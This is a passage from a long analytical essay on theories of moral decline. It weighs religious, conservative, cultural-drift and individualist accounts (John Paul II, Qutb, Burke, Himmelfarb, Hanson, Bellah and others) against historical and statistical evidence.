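He traced all this to what he called "the eclipse of the sense of God and of man". In his account, people who forget God come to regard a human being as just another organism, and life as property to manage. As they keep breaking the moral law, they become still less able to perceive God. Laws permitting abortion are thus both a symptom and a cause of decline. The outcome is a "culture of death", in which people treat a life that needs a great deal of care as useless or a burden, and conscience becomes so corrupted that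 it calls evil good.

As with Danforth's theory of unnoticed coldness, disagreement with this account can be counted as evidence for it. A doctor who thinks abortion is permissible may have a darkened conscience, or she may have a different view of what a foetus is. John Paul II partly addresses this problem by insisting that conscience never falls silent and that unbelievers can recognise the value of life by reason, with the hidden help of grace. But the more they can recognise without faith, the less reason there is to expect losing faith to blind them.

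The pope has a stronger case when he predicts that secular thinkers will stop protecting some human lives, because at least one influential secular theory does so. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has argued that a newborn is not yet a person in the morally important sense, and that parents may sometimes choose death for a severely disabled baby. Others defend that protection without any religious premise, as Harriet McBryde Johnson, an American lawyer with a neuromuscular disease, did when she debated Singer at Princeton in 2002.

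### An accident of the Reformation

The American historian Brad Gregory traces the loss of religious authority to the Reformation and thinks that nobody intended it. In *The Unintended Reformation* (2012), he describes late medieval Christians as sharing institutions and an idea of what life was for, though many of them fell short of it. Martin Luther and the other reformers blamed these failings on false doctrine and turned to scripture alone, but they could not agree on what scripture meant. In 1529, for example, Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg and failed to settle whether Christ's body is really present in the bread of communion.

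No authority remained that both sides would accept. Like Stout, Gregory traces liberal institutions to the wars that followed, which Europeans ended by treating faith as a private matter that individuals had the right to decide for themselves. He argues that an ethics of rights thereby replaced an ethics of the good. Rights determine what people may choose but not what is worth choosing, and he says most people filled that gap by buying things. He adds that even rights now lack support, because a scientific account of nature that includes only organisms has no place for dignity.

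The reformers acted on their moral convictions, but the result matched no one's. In this report's terms, Gregory describes a drift that ended, by his standard, in decline. But he also says that medieval Christendom failed, and he titles his conclusion "Against Nostalgia."

Comparing France with the United States casts doubt on Gregory's theory. If doctrinal conflict dissolves religious authority, Americans, with their hundreds of denominations, should have lost their faith early, and the French, among whom Catholicism had almost no rivals, should have kept theirs. Roughly the reverse happened. Gregory can answer that he is explaining the loss of shared moral authority rather than of belief. Americans certainly disagree about morals, but the French do too, even without many competing denominations.

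### Qutb and the new ignorance

Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian, saw the same decline in the Muslim world as in the West. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sayyid Qutb (1906—1966)* describes a teacher and writer who turned in his early forties to Islamism, the movement to order all of society by Islamic law. He returned from a study tour of the United States, which lasted from 1948 to 1950, impressed by its technology but disgusted by its morals. He joined the Muslim Brothers, Egypt's main Islamist organisation, and spent most of the years from 1954 to 1964 in prison. He published *Milestones* in 1964, and the government executed him two years later for conspiring to overthrow it.

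The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mythic Foundations of Radical Islam* (2004) quotes the opening of Qutb's *Milestones*, which describes humanity as on the brink of a precipice. Qutb thought the danger of annihilation was only a symptom, and that the disease was a lack of "vital values". He called this condition *jahiliyya*, an Arabic term for ignorance that also suggests barbarism. Muslims had mostly used the term for Arabia just before Muhammad, but Qutb applied it to every society not governed by the Shari'a, God's law, including all the Muslim countries of his day. He took the idea from the Indo-Pakistani writer Mawdudi, who, unlike Qutb, allowed that a society could be partly Muslim and partly ignorant.

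Qutb's explanation of decline resembles the pope's. In Qutb's view, anyone who makes laws and values for others claims an authority that belongs to God and turns other people into servants. *Secular totalitarian and islamist legal-political philosophy* (Suurland, 2012) quotes his claim that Islam exists to free people "from servitude to other human beings", and points out that this includes people in democracies, who obey laws made by humans.

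The two men drew very different conclusions. John Paul II wanted parliaments to respect a law that reason can know, and he praised movements that defended life without violence. Qutb denied that the people have any right to rule, and thought that only force could finally defeat jahiliyya. Suurland therefore classes him with totalitarian thinkers, who hold that people must be made free even against their will. A simpler objection is that God's law needs judges to interpret it and police to enforce it, so those who live under it still obey other people. Qutb himself severely criticised many past Muslim rulers as unjust.

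He also framed his theory so that evidence about conduct could not disprove it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that a society without the Shari'a might appear morally better than one with it, but assumed that the difference was temporary or only apparent.

Qutb measures decline from the generation of the Prophet's Companions in seventh-century Arabia. The first chapter of *Milestones*, which forms the Quran Project's *The Unique Qur’ānic Generation*, states that no generation of their calibre appeared again, though individuals sometimes did. In his account, Muslims then declined morally for some twelve centuries, even while their states and culture often prospered, and finally abandoned the Shari'a under pressure from Western imperialism. He held that the West had gone wrong separately, because its rulers imposed a corrupted Christianity that provoked a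 revolt against all religion.

By this reckoning, the decline began about eight centuries before Luther was born, and the medieval Christians whose common faith Gregory describes were already in error. Danforth placed the best times a century after the Reformation. John Paul II gives no firm date, but writes of acts that people "once unanimously considered criminal". These writers all attribute decline to lost authority, but they disagree about which authority was lost. Qutb, for example, would regard a Catholic revival that pleased a pope as more jahiliyya.

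### Religious accounts of moral progress

Not all religious thinkers believe the modern world is getting worse. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical mainly about artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) repeats the warning about foundations, arguing that people have stopped looking for the reasons human rights belong to everyone. Following his predecessor Francis, he fears that those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated population.

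But he also lists moral gains from the last two centuries, including the Red Cross, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the Refugee Convention of 1951, the American civil rights movement and the end of apartheid in South Africa. He describes the abolition of slavery as "a transformation of conscience", which makes it a change in belief as well as in law. John Paul II gave a shorter list, welcoming growing public opposition to war and to the death penalty.

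This is consistent, because people may hold a norm more firmly than their grandparents did and be less able to explain it, as many people can use a formula they couldn't derive. On this reading, Leo XIV is claiming that rights without a known foundation will give way under pressure, which could be true even if nothing has declined yet.

The dates still fit poorly with the claim that protection of the weak depends on shared religious authority, because that protection should then have been strongest when the authority was strongest. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to reduce pagans and Muslims to perpetual servitude. Nine of the twelve men who founded the British committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, a dissenting sect that English law in practice still kept out of Parliament. Their motive was religious, but they could campaign publicly only because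 their country no longer enforced a single faith, so the religious division that Gregory regrets helped make their campaign possible. In South Africa the Dutch Reformed Church defended apartheid from the Bible for decades, while other Christians, among them the Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu, led the campaign against it.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is relevant to Leo XIV's point about foundations. Brazil's delegates wanted it to say that God created human beings in his own image, but the final text does not mention God. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into human rights at the time, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights provided nobody asked them why. The Declaration has lasted for more than seventy-five years, but governments have violated it throughout that time. Its survival is therefore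 better evidence that people can agree on norms without agreeing on their basis than that such norms restrain anyone.

### What took the place of belief

In *A Secular Age* (2007), the Canadian Catholic philosopher Charles Taylor asks why hardly anyone in Western Europe could doubt God's existence in 1500, when by 2000 many people found disbelief the obvious position. He objects to what he calls subtraction stories, in which modern people are simply what remains once religion has gone. In the usual secular version, science removed superstition and left people free to follow reason and their natural wants.

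Taylor thinks people had to invent the secular outlook, and that Christians did much of the inventing. From the late Middle Ages, reformers in the Church tried to make ordinary believers, not only monks, live disciplined lives. Philosophers such as John Locke came to see society as something God had designed for people's mutual benefit. Later thinkers kept the idea of a society ordered for mutual benefit but left God out of it. By then they believed people could find in themselves the motive for universal goodwill that Christians had ascribed to grace. Taylor calls the result exclusive humanism, a moral outlook that aims at nothing beyond human flourishing.

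Taylor chiefly had secular writers in mind when he described subtraction stories, but a decline narrative can also be one, in which taking away God leaves selfishness. John Paul II comes close to this when he writes that losing the sense of God "inevitably leads to a practical materialism". The novelist George Eliot lost her Christian faith at twenty-two and later told a friend that God was inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty absolute. For people like her, a demanding morality replaced belief. Taylor went further in an earlier lecture, *A Catholic Modernity?*, arguing that secular culture had carried some Christian ideals, such as universal human rights, to lengths that Christendom never had and perhaps never could.

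The new outlook may not last. Taylor himself worries that goodwill based on a high opinion of human beings can turn to contempt when the people being helped disappoint their helpers. His criticism means that the loss of belief isn't enough by itself to predict a society's morals, which also depend on what its members came to believe instead.

### Conduct in more and less religious countries

The least religious countries do not have the worst conduct, which counts against the claim that losing religion makes people behave badly. The sociologist Phil Zuckerman spent fourteen months in Scandinavia and interviewed nearly 150 Danes and Swedes for *Society without God* (2008). He found widespread indifference to religion in societies with little violent crime, honest officials and generous care for the old and sick. Brazil, where the great majority believe in God, has for years had a homicide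 rate some twenty times that of the Czech Republic, one of the least religious countries in Europe.

Less religious countries tend to have lower homicide rates, but this doesn't show that religion causes murder, and very religious Indonesia reports few homicides. Rich countries with effective police and welfare states tend to have both less crime and less religion. Age matters as well, since young men commit most violence and poor, religious countries have more of them. Causation may also run the other way. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people turn to religion when life is precarious, in which case the conditions that produce crime would also make people more religious. Stalin's officially atheist government killed Soviet citizens on an enormous scale, but it had also destroyed every institution that might have restrained it, including churches.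 The comparisons do rule out the strong claim that a society can't be decent without widespread religious belief.

Studies of individuals in one country avoid some of these problems, and their results are more favorable to religion. Colin Baier and Bradley Wright reviewed sixty studies in 2001 and found that religious people commit somewhat less crime, with an average correlation of about −0.12. In *American Grace* (2010), Robert Putnam and David Campbell reported that American churchgoers volunteer and give more, to secular as well as religious causes. But friendships within the congregation predicted this generosity better than any belief about God, which suggests that losing a religious community may do more harm than losing religious belief.

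People who are already conscientious may be more likely to go to church, which would explain some of these results. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman addressed this problem in 2008 by studying American states that had repealed laws against Sunday trading. After the repeals, churchgoing and donations fell, and drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious. This is fairly good evidence that losing religious practice can worsen conduct, at least in the short run and in matters of self-restraint.

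A Catholic could object that this evidence measures the wrong conduct, because the culture of death concerns abortion and euthanasia. The pope's fears about euthanasia have largely come true. Countries including the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and Spain have legalised it since 1995, and European surveys show that people with weaker religious belief are more accepting of it. But Gilda Sedgh and colleagues estimated in 2016 that women in Latin America had abortions at more than twice the rate of women in western Europe, although Latin America is largely Catholic and most of its countries then restricted abortion tightly. Such estimates are uncertain where abortion is illegal, and poor access to contraception probably explains much of the gap. Even so, a decline in the belief that abortion is wrong need not lead to more abortions.

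### Living on inherited belief

Believers reply that secular societies such as Denmark and Sweden still rely on the morals of their religious ancestors. Friedrich Nietzsche, himself a critic of Christianity, mocked George Eliot for keeping Christian morality without the Christian God. He thought that people who gave up the one had no right to the other, and that the English had failed to notice this. In the 1960s the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde wrote that the free, secular state depends on conditions it cannot itself guarantee. Germany's 1949 constitution seems to illustrate the point. Its preamble mentions responsibility before God, and it forbids any majority to abolish the principle of human dignity, the safeguard that John Paul II thought a society without God would lack. Most of the Scandinavians in Zuckerman's study, too, still had their children baptised, though few could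 say why.

Much of this history is right, but people can continue a practice for reasons other than those that started it. Christian monks and nuns founded many of Europe's hospitals, and an atheist nurse in one of them today may be as devoted to her patients as any nun. Anyone who says the nurse's devotion depends on inherited religious belief, rather than on reasons of her own, has to predict that her devotion, or her grandchildren's, will fade. Those who make this reply rarely say how many generations that should take.

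Sweden offers a partial test, since few Swedes have gone to church regularly for most of a century. If they were living off moral habits inherited from Christianity, their protection of the weak should have shrunk, or at best stayed the same. Yet in 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, a protection that earlier Lutheran Swedes, who knew the proverb about sparing the rod, would have found absurd. In neighbouring Denmark, however, more than nine in ten women who learn that a foetus has Down's syndrome choose an abortion, which John Paul II would have seen as the rejection of the weak he described. Whether the Danish figure marks a loss depends on the moral standing of a foetus, which data on how many Danes believe in God don't help to settle.

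## Inherited institutions and norms: the conservative account

Conservatives who attribute moral decline to the loss of inherited norms think that customs and institutions store the experience of many generations, most of which no one could put into words. A norm can therefore be worth keeping even if no god commanded it and nobody can say what it is for. In their account, reformers ask for the reason behind a custom, get a poor answer and abolish it. The harm comes later, often to people who had no part in the reform, and by then few people connect it with the custom's abolition.

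The clearest example is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and resting it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook might drop the other steps, and the slow poisoning might not show for years. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there.

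It is less clear that marriage vows and sexual taboos work like the manioc procedure. A doctor can measure cyanide, and everyone agrees that poisoning is bad. When a moral norm disappears, people often disagree about whether the supposed harm is really a harm.

### Burke and the French reformers

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, gave the argument its classic form in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). The French National Assembly had confiscated the Church's land and was replacing the old provinces with new departments of roughly equal size. Burke objected to redesigning a society from first principles, though he accepted some change and wrote that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations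 and of ages". He even defended prejudice, by which he meant settled opinions that people don't rethink each time. The right prejudice, he argued, lets a person do his duty from habit in a moment of temptation, when having to reason it out might make him hesitate.

Burke also thought that the early results of a reform are a poor guide to its value. An arrangement that looks harmful at first may do good later, and attractive schemes often begin well and end badly. He concluded that politics requires more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime.

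In one impressive forecast, Burke expected that, with the old habits of obedience gone, the army would eventually follow some popular general, who would then be master of France. Napoleon seized power nine years later. But war and bankruptcy also helped bring him to power, and not every reform that Burke disliked turned out badly. The French still use the departments, for example.

Mary Wollstonecraft answered Burke within weeks, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790). She argued that his reverence for what is old would justify slavery forever. Burke didn't accept that conclusion, and in 1780 he had drafted a plan to regulate the slave trade and gradually end it. But to reject slavery he had to judge an old institution by a standard of justice, and French reformers could say they were doing the same.

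### Nisbet and the bodies between state and individual

In *The Quest for Community* (1953), the American sociologist Robert Nisbet described how the loss spreads, focusing on the groups that stand between the state and the individual, such as the family, the guild, the parish and the village. He argued that people stay loyal to a group because it does something they need, not merely for company. A guild trained apprentices and supported members' widows, and a village managed the common fields. When the state takes over these jobs, the group may survive as a pastime, but its members no longer depend on it, and its moral rules lose their force.

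State power and individual freedom therefore grow together. A person whom guild and parish no longer control is freer than his grandfather was, but he can turn only to the government when he is in trouble. Nisbet saw this in the French Revolution, whose leaders abolished the guilds and in 1791 banned workers' associations in the name of individual liberty. He thought isolated people still want to belong somewhere, and that totalitarian parties won them over by offering the nation or the party as one great community.

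Germany is a difficult case for that last claim. In "Bowling for Fascism" (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that, across 229 German towns, the Nazi party recruited members faster where people had more clubs and associations. Nisbet could reply that choirs and bowling clubs did no essential work, so they weren't the kind of group he meant. The Scandinavian countries raise a different doubt. Their governments took over much of the care of the old and the sick, yet their citizens trust one another and volunteer at high rates. The decline of American associations that Robert Putnam documented fits Nisbet's account better, though it has other possible causes.

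Nisbet's concern doesn't depend on his account of totalitarianism, and some writers who believe in moral progress share it. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly accept that the past few centuries brought large moral gains worldwide. But they think nation-states, international corporations and global markets, which developed over the same period, have weakened many of the small communities within them. They cite a study by Ed Diener and colleagues of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships are virtually necessary for being very happy. If Brownstein and Kelly are right, a society can become fairer to strangers while its members lose much of what made their own lives good. They don't think either change has to cause the other.

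### Himmelfarb's figures

Gertrude Himmelfarb, an American historian of Victorian Britain, tried to measure moral decline in *The De-moralization of Society* (1995). De-moralization is the process by which people come to see conduct they once judged wrong as morally neutral. Himmelfarb found evidence of it in the shift from talking about virtues, which were the same for everyone, to talking about values, which each person may choose. In her account, Victorians of all classes largely accepted the virtues of work, thrift, chastity and self-help, and taught them through families, chapels, Sunday schools and mutual insurance clubs. They also designed poor relief to be less attractive than paid work.

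Himmelfarb's English figures fall and then rise steeply. Births outside marriage dropped from 7 percent of all births in 1845 to under 4 percent at the end of the century. Except during the two world wars, they stayed near 5 percent until 1960 and then climbed to 32 percent by 1992. The police recorded about 480 serious offences per 100,000 people in 1857, about 250 in 1901 and about 10,000 in 1991. Himmelfarb argued that poverty couldn't explain this pattern, because the English were far poorer in 1901 than in 1991.

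That is a good argument against a simple economic explanation, but the fortyfold rise in crime since 1901 is misleading. By 1991 people had telephones to call the police, insurers who wanted a police report, and many more things worth stealing. Homicide, which is harder to overlook, less than doubled per head over the same ninety years. The meaning of the birth figures also changed. By the early 1990s about half of the babies born outside marriage in England had parents who lived together, so a rise in unmarried births did not mean an equal rise in fatherless homes.

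### After the 1990s

Himmelfarb treated crime and unmarried births as signs of the same moral decline, which implied that they should have kept rising together. Other writers made more definite claims. The political scientist Charles Murray wrote in 1993 that illegitimacy was the most important social problem of the time because it drove crime, drugs, poverty and much else. In 1995 John DiIulio, then at Princeton, predicted a wave of young "super-predators" who would be violent because they had grown up in "moral poverty", without adults to teach them right from wrong.

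The wave never came. Arrests of American juveniles for murder fell by more than half between 1993 and 2000, and in 2012 DiIulio joined other scholars in telling the Supreme Court that the prediction had been wrong. Official statistics show how far the two signs have separated since Himmelfarb wrote:

| Measure | Early 1990s | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes per 100,000 people, United States | 758 (1991) | 359 (2024) |
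| Births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19, United States | 62 (1991) | 13 (2023) |
| Births outside marriage, United States | 30% (1991) | 40% (2023) |
| Births outside marriage, England and Wales | 32% (1992) | 51% (2021) |
| Children living with two parents, United States | 73% (1990) | 71% (2023) |

Crime fell steeply in England and Wales too. The national crime survey, which asks people about crimes they have experienced whether or not they told the police, shows a drop of roughly three-quarters between 1995 and the early 2020s, excluding fraud and computer crime.

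Three in ten American children born in 1991 had unmarried mothers. When the children born that year reached the peak age for crime, around 2010, violent crime was far lower than it had been in 1991, which is evidence against the claim that unmarried births lead to crime. On average, children who grow up with one parent still do worse at school and earn less later, but researchers disagree about how much of this the parent's absence causes.

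A defender of Himmelfarb could say that crime fell because Americans locked up more offenders, not because they became more virtuous. Imprisonment probably explains part of the fall, but crime also fell in Canada during the 1990s without a similar rise in imprisonment. Better contraception explains much of the fall in teenage births, but teenagers also changed their behaviour. The share of American high-school students who told a government survey that they had had sex fell from 54 percent in 1991 to 30 percent in 2021.

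Conservatives can still argue that the harm is showing up elsewhere, perhaps in loneliness or falling birth rates. They may be right, but anyone who watches enough trends will find one that is getting worse, whereas Murray and DiIulio said in advance which trend would worsen.

### Deneen and the inheritance that runs down

Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at the University of Notre Dame, published *Why Liberalism Failed* in 2018, when American crime had been falling for most of a quarter-century. He argued that liberalism failed because it succeeded. In his account, older writers understood liberty as self-government, which people had to learn by restraining their appetites, and liberals redefined it as the absence of constraint. But he thinks a liberal society still needs citizens who keep their promises, raise children and look after their neighbours. People learn to do these things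 in families, churches and small communities, and on his view liberalism weakens the authority of these institutions and cannot replace the norms they pass on.

Like Nisbet, Deneen thinks that the state grows as custom retreats. One of his examples is American colleges, which once limited when and where male and female students could meet. They dropped those rules as oppressive, and the federal government later pressed them to set up formal procedures for dealing with sexual misconduct. Deneen says the law then had to restrain people as manners once had. But the older rules also put women under curfews that men didn't face, and they did little for a woman whose attacker was a respectable young man she had agreed to meet.

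Böckenförde argued only that a free state cannot guarantee the conditions it depends on. Deneen claims that liberalism destroys them, which should make each generation less self-controlled than the last. But Americans born around 2000, whose parents mostly grew up after the changes of the 1960s, drank less as teenagers and committed fewer crimes than their parents' generation. Law did not simply take the place of habit, because the American imprisonment rate has fallen by more than a quarter since about 2008 without a lasting rise in violent crime. Trust fits Deneen's account better. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from nearly half in 1972 to about a third by 2018.

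### Norms that deserved to go

The conservative account assumes that the lost norms did some good. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that many did not. They use the term "proper de-moralization" for cases where people rightly stop condemning something, such as lending at interest, homosexual behaviour, interracial marriage, or refusing to die for king and country. They describe the old prohibitions as "surplus moral constraints", which limit people's freedom without justification.

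These constraints can outlast the laws that enforced them. A gay man who has learned to think of his desires as sinful may deny himself love and companionship long after the state has stopped punishing gay relationships. A man who feels bound to answer every insult with violence may die in a duel he thinks is wrong. In both cases the harm comes from a norm the man has internalized, so people may gain little from a change in the law until they also give up the norm.

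Buchanan and Powell assume that a norm must be justified by its effects on people's freedom and welfare, and that an appeal to scripture or tradition is not enough. John Paul II would have rejected several items on their list. Buchanan and Powell also recognise that people can stop condemning things that really are wrong, as when many Germans under the Nazis came to think it permissible to treat Jews in ways they would once have thought it wrong to treat anyone.

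People can also replace a norm instead of dropping it. In *"Demoralization" and Moral Progress*, Hedoin uses "demoralization" only for cases where people stop judging a practice morally at all. By that definition, much of what has changed since the Victorians is not "de-moralization". Most people in Western countries no longer condemn unmarried mothers, but they condemn drunk drivers, parents who beat their children and people who use racial insults, often more severely than their grandparents did.

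### Why a bad norm can last

Conservatives can answer that a norm wouldn't have survived for centuries if it were useless or harmful. Buchanan and Powell reply that harmful norms survive for many reasons. Some norms benefit a powerful minority. The rulers of many newly independent countries kept the criminal justice systems that colonial governments had designed to protect themselves from the population. Other norms once made sense but no longer do. A reputation for avenging insults protects herders in places without police, where a thief can steal a family's whole livelihood, but it gets people killed in a modern city.

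Some norms last because the first people to stop would be worse off. Chinese footbinding survived for this reason even though it harmed almost everyone involved. It began among the wealthy and spread. Once nearly every family did it, it no longer gave a girl an advantage in finding a husband, but a family that stopped alone might leave its daughter unable to marry. Reformers solved this problem by forming societies whose members pledged together to stop.

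Even a norm that helps a group survive may be wrong. Hostility to outsiders may have protected early human groups from attack and disease, but that doesn't make it just. Buchanan and Powell conclude that a norm's survival isn't even preliminary evidence that it does any good. This goes too far, because the manioc procedure did survive by keeping people healthy. A norm's long history is a reason to look for a hidden benefit, but we can learn little from it about who benefits and who bears the burden.

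Conservatives also warn that society is a seamless web, so that removing one thread may unravel the rest. Buchanan and Powell reply that evolutionary selection can improve something only if its parts can change separately and in small steps. If every change to a norm disturbed all the others, cultures could never have adapted, and there would be no reason to expect their customs to contain any wisdom. A conservative who thinks that customs are well adapted must therefore accept that people can alter some of them safely. This refutes the strong version of the metaphor but doesn't establish which customs people can safely alter.

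The authors admit as much. Some rules may resemble parade-ground drill, which is useless in battle but teaches soldiers to obey orders that matter. They even allow that stigma against unmarried mothers might benefit women overall in an unjust society that gives such mothers no support. That stigma could do terrible harm. An official commission in Ireland examined eighteen homes and other institutions that took in unmarried mothers between 1922 and 1998, and found that about 9,000 of some 57,000 children had died in them. The example also suggests that a country can reduce the need for such stigma by helping unmarried mothers.

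Since nobody can foresee every effect, Buchanan and Powell recommend limited experiments. A government can first allow a practice in a few places or under strict conditions, then extend the permission if little goes wrong. Such trials have contradicted opponents' confident warnings that interracial marriage would cause social chaos, that same-sex weddings would damage marriage, and that in vitro fertilisation would have dire psychological consequences. But limited experiments work best for detecting effects that appear quickly and nearby. Burke worried about harm that takes a generation to appear. By then the practice may have spread everywhere, and the old habit may be hard to restore.

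### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, offers an explanation that Burke lacked of how useful experience got into customs. He thinks this could happen without anyone understanding it, because groups with harmful customs lost out to their neighbours. He made the argument in "Beware Cultural Drift", a 2024 essay in *Quillette*, and discussed it in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). He uses "cultural drift" to mean untested change in a culture's basic norms that tends to make the culture less able to survive.

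In his blog post *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A culture stays viable only if variety and selection keep up with the pace of change, just as a car stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for its speed. Three centuries ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and whose people lived close to starvation. Those who adopted a bad custom soon suffered for it through war, famine or disease, and their neighbours replaced them.

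Since then governments have merged local cultures into national ones, and educated elites everywhere have come to share similar values. Wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die. Norms also change faster, because people admire activists who campaign to change them. Hanson worries about the norms that nearly everyone shares, such as those on marriage, gender, schooling and work. He doesn't worry about technology or business methods, because firms can vary and test these separately.

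He compares cultures to companies, whose internal cultures usually decay. Managers rarely manage to repair them, even though they have a lot of money at stake and can fire people. Industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. A single world culture has no rival to replace it, and nobody has a manager's power to repair it.

Hanson also doubts that people change their morals because they have learned something. In the interview he says it's hard to find any new fact or argument behind the acceptance of homosexuality, since earlier societies had accepted it too. But Americans in 1950 didn't necessarily know what the ancient Greeks knew. His host, Jim Rutt, had grown up where people despised homosexuals, and he changed his mind in the late 1970s after working alongside gay colleagues. Rutt learned something from that experience, even if some ancient Athenians already knew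 it.

Hanson prefers to compare moral change to fashion. In *Beware Moral Fashion* he argues that people gain status by joining a new moral cause early, much as they do by wearing new clothes early. Discomfort and expense limit how far clothing fashions can go, but he sees no obvious limit on morals, which he describes as following something like a random walk. One reader replied that morals seem to be moving steadily towards utilitarianism. Hanson himself suggests elsewhere that change has a direction, with rich societies returning to the habits of foragers, including more leisure and promiscuity and less religion and war. His argument can hold even if the change isn't random, because it depends only on the claim that norms now change without regard to whether they help a culture last.

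### Falling fertility as the main sign

Hanson's main evidence is that people in most rich countries and many others have too few children to replace themselves. He uses the Mormons to show that a shared culture is responsible. In 1900 they were a separate people, with distinctive families and many children. Their church then chose to integrate them into American life, and Hanson says their birth rate now follows the national decline with a lag of about twenty years. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have kept themselves separate and still have large families. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles about every twenty years. At that rate, there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries.

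He expects world population to peak and then shrink, innovation to nearly stop, and groups like these to inherit the world. The decline in births is real, but his explanation is open to doubt. French birth rates began falling in the late eighteenth century, when Europe still had many peasant cultures, wars and epidemics. Contraception, schooling for girls and the survival of more infants would all lower births even in a world of many separate cultures.

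Hanson's forecast is weaker than his diagnosis. The Mormons show that a fertile minority can join the majority, and the Amish could do the same over the next two hundred years. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by an interviewer who largely accepts Hanson's diagnosis, questions the link between population and innovation. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economic research.

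### Survival as a standard

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, a culture's failure to survive isn't obviously a moral failure. Buchanan and Powell's point applies here too, since a norm can help a group multiply by treating half its members badly. In the terms used here, even the old selection whose loss Hanson regrets produced drift, because it rewarded survival regardless of any moral standard.

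In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic responding to a talk Hanson gave in 2024 asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. Hanson says he wants people to look at their culture from the outside. From there, the Amish replacing liberal Westerners would be selection working as it should. Yet the losses Hanson names (a less liberal world, less innovation and the disappearance of precious things our civilisation has made) are losses by the standards of the culture he claims to be standing outside.

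He replies in the comments that people value things about their culture that a very different successor would discard. Romans who loved Roman culture, he argues, should have wanted to stop Christians from replacing it, and the outside view is useful because it shows people a threat they would otherwise miss. *Our Big Oops* argues more generally that badly adapted lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist.

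This makes survival a means to other ends, which is reasonable, but it also limits what people should give up for it. Suppose a country could raise its birth rate only by keeping girls out of school. Someone who values liberal culture because it educates girls would lose her reason for saving the lineage if she saved it this way. She might prefer to leave fewer descendants, or to hope that the Amish come to share her values. Hanson's argument is stronger where the sacrifice is smaller, for instance if earlier marriage and shorter schooling for both sexes would be enough.

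He doesn't treat survival as the only standard either. He says reviving poverty, war and disease might help restore selection, but at "obviously severe costs". If survival were all that mattered, a famine that eliminated badly adapted cultures would count as an improvement.

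## Individualism, markets and consumption as causes of moral loss

Nisbet and Deneen thought that the state and liberal doctrine had weakened the family, the parish and the village. Other critics blame what people have come to want for themselves and how much of life they buy and sell. Some argue that individualism leads people to treat their ties to others as optional, so an obligation lasts only as long as the relationship satisfies them. Others argue that people who constantly buy and sell in markets learn to calculate their own advantage in matters where they once felt an obligation.

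Many writers blame both individualism and markets for moral loss, but one can exist without the other. The Soviet Union had suppressed most private trade, yet by the 1970s it had one of the highest divorce rates in the world.

### Ties that people can leave

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, helped make "individualism" a common word. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he distinguished it from selfishness. A selfish person puts himself before everyone, while an individualist calmly withdraws into a circle of family and friends and leaves the wider society to look after itself. Tocqueville thought equality encouraged this, because people who are neither masters nor servants can easily imagine they owe nobody anything. He believed Americans resisted it by running their own towns and forming associations for every purpose,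 which reminded them that they needed each other.

The sociologist Robert Bellah and four colleagues took the title of *Habits of the Heart* (1985) from Tocqueville. Between 1979 and 1984 they interviewed more than 200 white, middle-class Americans about love and marriage, therapy, local politics and activism. They asked people how they wanted to live and pressed them to say why.

One interviewee, a California businessman given the pseudonym Brian Palmer, had put his career first until his marriage ended. He later remarried and gave much more of his time to his family. When asked why this life was better, he said mainly that he found it more satisfying. The interviewers thought that he was living more admirably than before, but that he could describe the change only as a new preference. A nurse given the pseudonym Sheila Larson called her religion "Sheilaism", by which she meant listening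 to her own little voice.

Bellah and his colleagues concluded that individualism was the first moral language of the Americans they interviewed. Some judged a commitment by what they got out of it and others by whether it expressed who they were. Neither standard gave them a good reason to keep a commitment that no longer met it. Many also knew older moral languages, from the Bible and from the ideal of the active citizen, but used them less easily. This is a claim about moral concepts, and long interviews are a sensible way to investigate it because a survey can't show which of the two meanings a person gives to a marriage vow.

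But interviews from around 1980 can't show that anything had changed, because nobody had put the same questions to Americans in 1880. A farmer of that time might have explained no better than Palmer why he stayed with his wife. When the interviewers asked Palmer why lying is wrong, he ended up saying that it just is. Jeffrey Stout, discussing the interviews in *Ethics after Babel*, pointed out that most of us are surer that lying is wrong than of any reason we could give, so running out of reasons is not a sign of moral poverty.

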